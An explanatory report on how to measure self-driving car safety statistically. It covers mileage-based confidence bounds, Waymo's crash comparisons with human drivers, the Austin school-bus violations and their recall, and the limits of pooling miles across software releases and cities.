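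Under this method, a single death raises the total distance needed to support the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This happens because the partial beliefs allow nearly all of the 90% to be assigned to an almost perfect car, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles, and observing even one death makes such a car implausible. The exact Poisson method needs 435 million miles with one death. As with confidence intervals, the team should choose its method before it sees any results.

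Zhao and colleagues left decisions about gradual deployment for later work, but the same worst-case reasoning shows why small steps help. With the 90% prior, the chance that the first million miles are free of deaths might be only about 90%. If they are, the chance that the next million will also be free of deaths is at least 97%, and for the next 100,000 miles it is at least 99.6%, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. Each safe stage justifies a somewhat larger one, as long as the car and the roads stay the same.

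### Counting misses in driving logs

Near misses and missed encounters are much more common than deaths, so a team can learn about them sooner, but someone has to find them in the recordings. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, finds these events. Software flags possible events at a low threshold so that it overlooks as few as possible. Several tiers of reviewers then reject the false alarms and pass doubtful cases up to more experienced colleagues. To save time, each tier reviews only a random sample of what it receives.

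The estimate scales up the confirmed events to allow for the ones nobody has reviewed yet. Suppose, for illustration, that software flags 2,000 candidates in 10 million miles. The first tier reviews 500 and passes on 40, and the second reviews 20 of those and confirms four. The estimated total is

4 × (2,000/500) × (40/20) = 32 events, or 3.2 per million miles.

The estimate of 32 comes from only four events that the reviewers confirmed, each of which stands for eight. Treating the 32 as a real count would give a 95% interval of 22 to 45, which is too narrow. Waymo's preferred method uses the gamma distribution, and in this simple case it multiplies the exact Poisson interval for four events by eight, giving 9 to 82. In simulations with rare events and little review, nominal 90% intervals based on the normal curve or the bootstrap contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time. The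 gamma intervals contained it about 97% of the time, but were up to three times as wide as the bootstrap ones.

All of this corrects for events that nobody has reviewed, but not for events that the software never flagged or that a reviewer wrongly rejected, because the paper assumes that the software and the reviewers make no mistakes. That assumption is least reliable for misses, because the car's own logs may omit the objects it failed to detect.

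A team can measure this loss by hiding known events in the recordings. If the process finds 45 of 50, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% lower bound of 80%. Dividing the upper limit of 82 events by 0.80 raises it to about 102. If the hidden events are easier to spot than real ones, the result will be too optimistic.

A second source of events can serve the same purpose. Suppose roadside cameras record 20 missed encounters and the log review found 15 of them. The review then finds about 75% of events, so if it found 30 in all, the true total is about 40. The true total is higher if both sources tend to overlook the same events, as two sensors can.

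Takeovers by a safety driver are a poor substitute for reviewed events. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes intervene when there is no danger and sometimes fail to notice a danger that passes without harm. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention, so the number of takeovers can fall faster than the risk.

### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo publishes the largest public record of driving without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas. The company compares the number of crashes they had on ordinary streets with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

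| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

These differences are far too large to be chance. For pedestrians, the exact Poisson interval for seven crashes is 2.8 to 14.4, so the reduction is between about 84% and 97% if the benchmark of 93 is right. Crashes with a serious injury or death fell by 95%, which works out to about three instead of 58.

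The record is less informative about rarer kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and that difference isn't statistically significant. In Atlanta, the cars had no serious-injury crashes, a 100% reduction from the roughly two that human drivers would have had over the same distance. But even if the cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have had a 15% chance of having none.

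At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would barely support the claim that the cars are as safe as human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles have turned out to be achievable, but only by a service that was already carrying the public.

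The benchmark is uncertain too. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury rate upward. This adjustment increases Waymo's calculated overall reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's researchers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent check that took the opposite approach to the reporting problem, counting only the robotaxi crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based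 on a small sample. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's service has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of street, but weaker evidence about its classifiers. Seven pedestrian injuries give a 95% upper bound on the pedestrian injury rate of about one per 21 million miles, which would rule out a prediction of one per 10 million. Converting that bound into a missed-encounter rate would require knowing how many pedestrians the cars had to react to and what share of misses end in injury.

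### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

During the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the city's school district to Waymo, counted 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and 20 November 2025, or 1.5 a week. In one of them, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

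Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicts what other road users will do. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The car had usually recognised the bus before it failed, so a test of the classifier alone would have recorded a correct detection. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

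A later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, describes a car that stopped for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

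Waymo's failures are easier to count than its encounters with stopped school buses. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered one (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but there is no known public answer. The nearest figure comes from Waymo's safety chief, quoted by Education Week (2026) as saying that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States.

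If "thousands" means 2,000 to 10,000 encounters a week, and Austin's share of them equals its 8% share of Waymo's total miles, Austin would have about 155 to 775 encounters a week. With 1.5 violations a week, the failure rate would be roughly one in 100 to one in 500 encounters. Random variation in the 19 violations widens that range by up to about 60% in either direction, and the assumed share could easily be wrong by more. It is also unclear whether the statement's count includes encounters with moving buses.

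The failure count may be too low as well. Austin's bus drivers hadn't reported the violations, and the district's police found them by reviewing video from the buses' cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are probably more cases in places where buses don't have cameras.

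Violation counts are easy to misread without the number of encounters. A robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and may meet many more school buses than a private car does, so comparing violations per vehicle can make it look worse than it is. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* does this when it compares one illegal pass for every four Waymo vehicles with one offender among every 263 ordinary vehicles, and concludes that Waymo is 65 times worse. Comparing total violations is misleading in the other direction, because human drivers make most of the trips. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) cites thousands of violations in Austin that school year, most of them by human drivers.

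### Did the fix work?

A change in the rate is easier to judge than the rate itself, as long as the number of encounters per week stays about the same. At 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks with no violations would happen by chance only 5% of the time. In its letter, the district counted five violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place. About three would have been expected in those two weeks at the earlier rate, so there was no sign of an improvement. But Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of the five violations may have involved cars with the old software.

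Violations continued after that date. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports one on 25 March 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault in 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix.

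Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, so the problem continued, but its rate may still have fallen. The first known event from the software fault came eight weeks before the fix was complete, while the new inquiry opened almost 51 weeks after it. With invented counts of 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is hidden in the published filing, so readers can't calculate the real change. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but a violation that no camera records doesn't lead to a citation.

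### Old miles, new software and new cities

By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about 2 million a week, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. The school-bus fault appeared only with the August release, so it could not have been found in those first 100 million miles. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or 14 million miles, a rate of one per 1.2 million miles. Including the earlier 100 million miles would make the rate look eight times lower.

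Waymo pools miles across releases because dividing them would leave too few per release for a comparison. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, and the company uses a separate approval process to decide whether a new release is safe. But pooled miles can't support a confidence bound for the newest release unless the team has good reason to think that release is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

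Zhao and colleagues calculate how much that assumption matters. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles its claim required. If the team is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the strong prior belief applied only to the old version. Paired tests of the two versions on the same scenes can help justify such confidence, but only for the kinds of scene they include, so the August release would probably have passed a test without stopped school buses.

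The same calculation applies to a move to a new city, where road layouts, weather and the behaviour of other drivers may differ. In Waymo's data, the human injury-crash benchmark is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so miles driven in one city can't simply replace miles driven in the other.

New types of road add encounters that earlier miles didn't include. City-street miles, for example, contain no freeway construction zones, however many miles the cars drive. In July 2026, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) disclosed that its cars could enter these zones and drive through them at speed, in some cases because they failed to recognise the zone. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways because it has too few miles on them.
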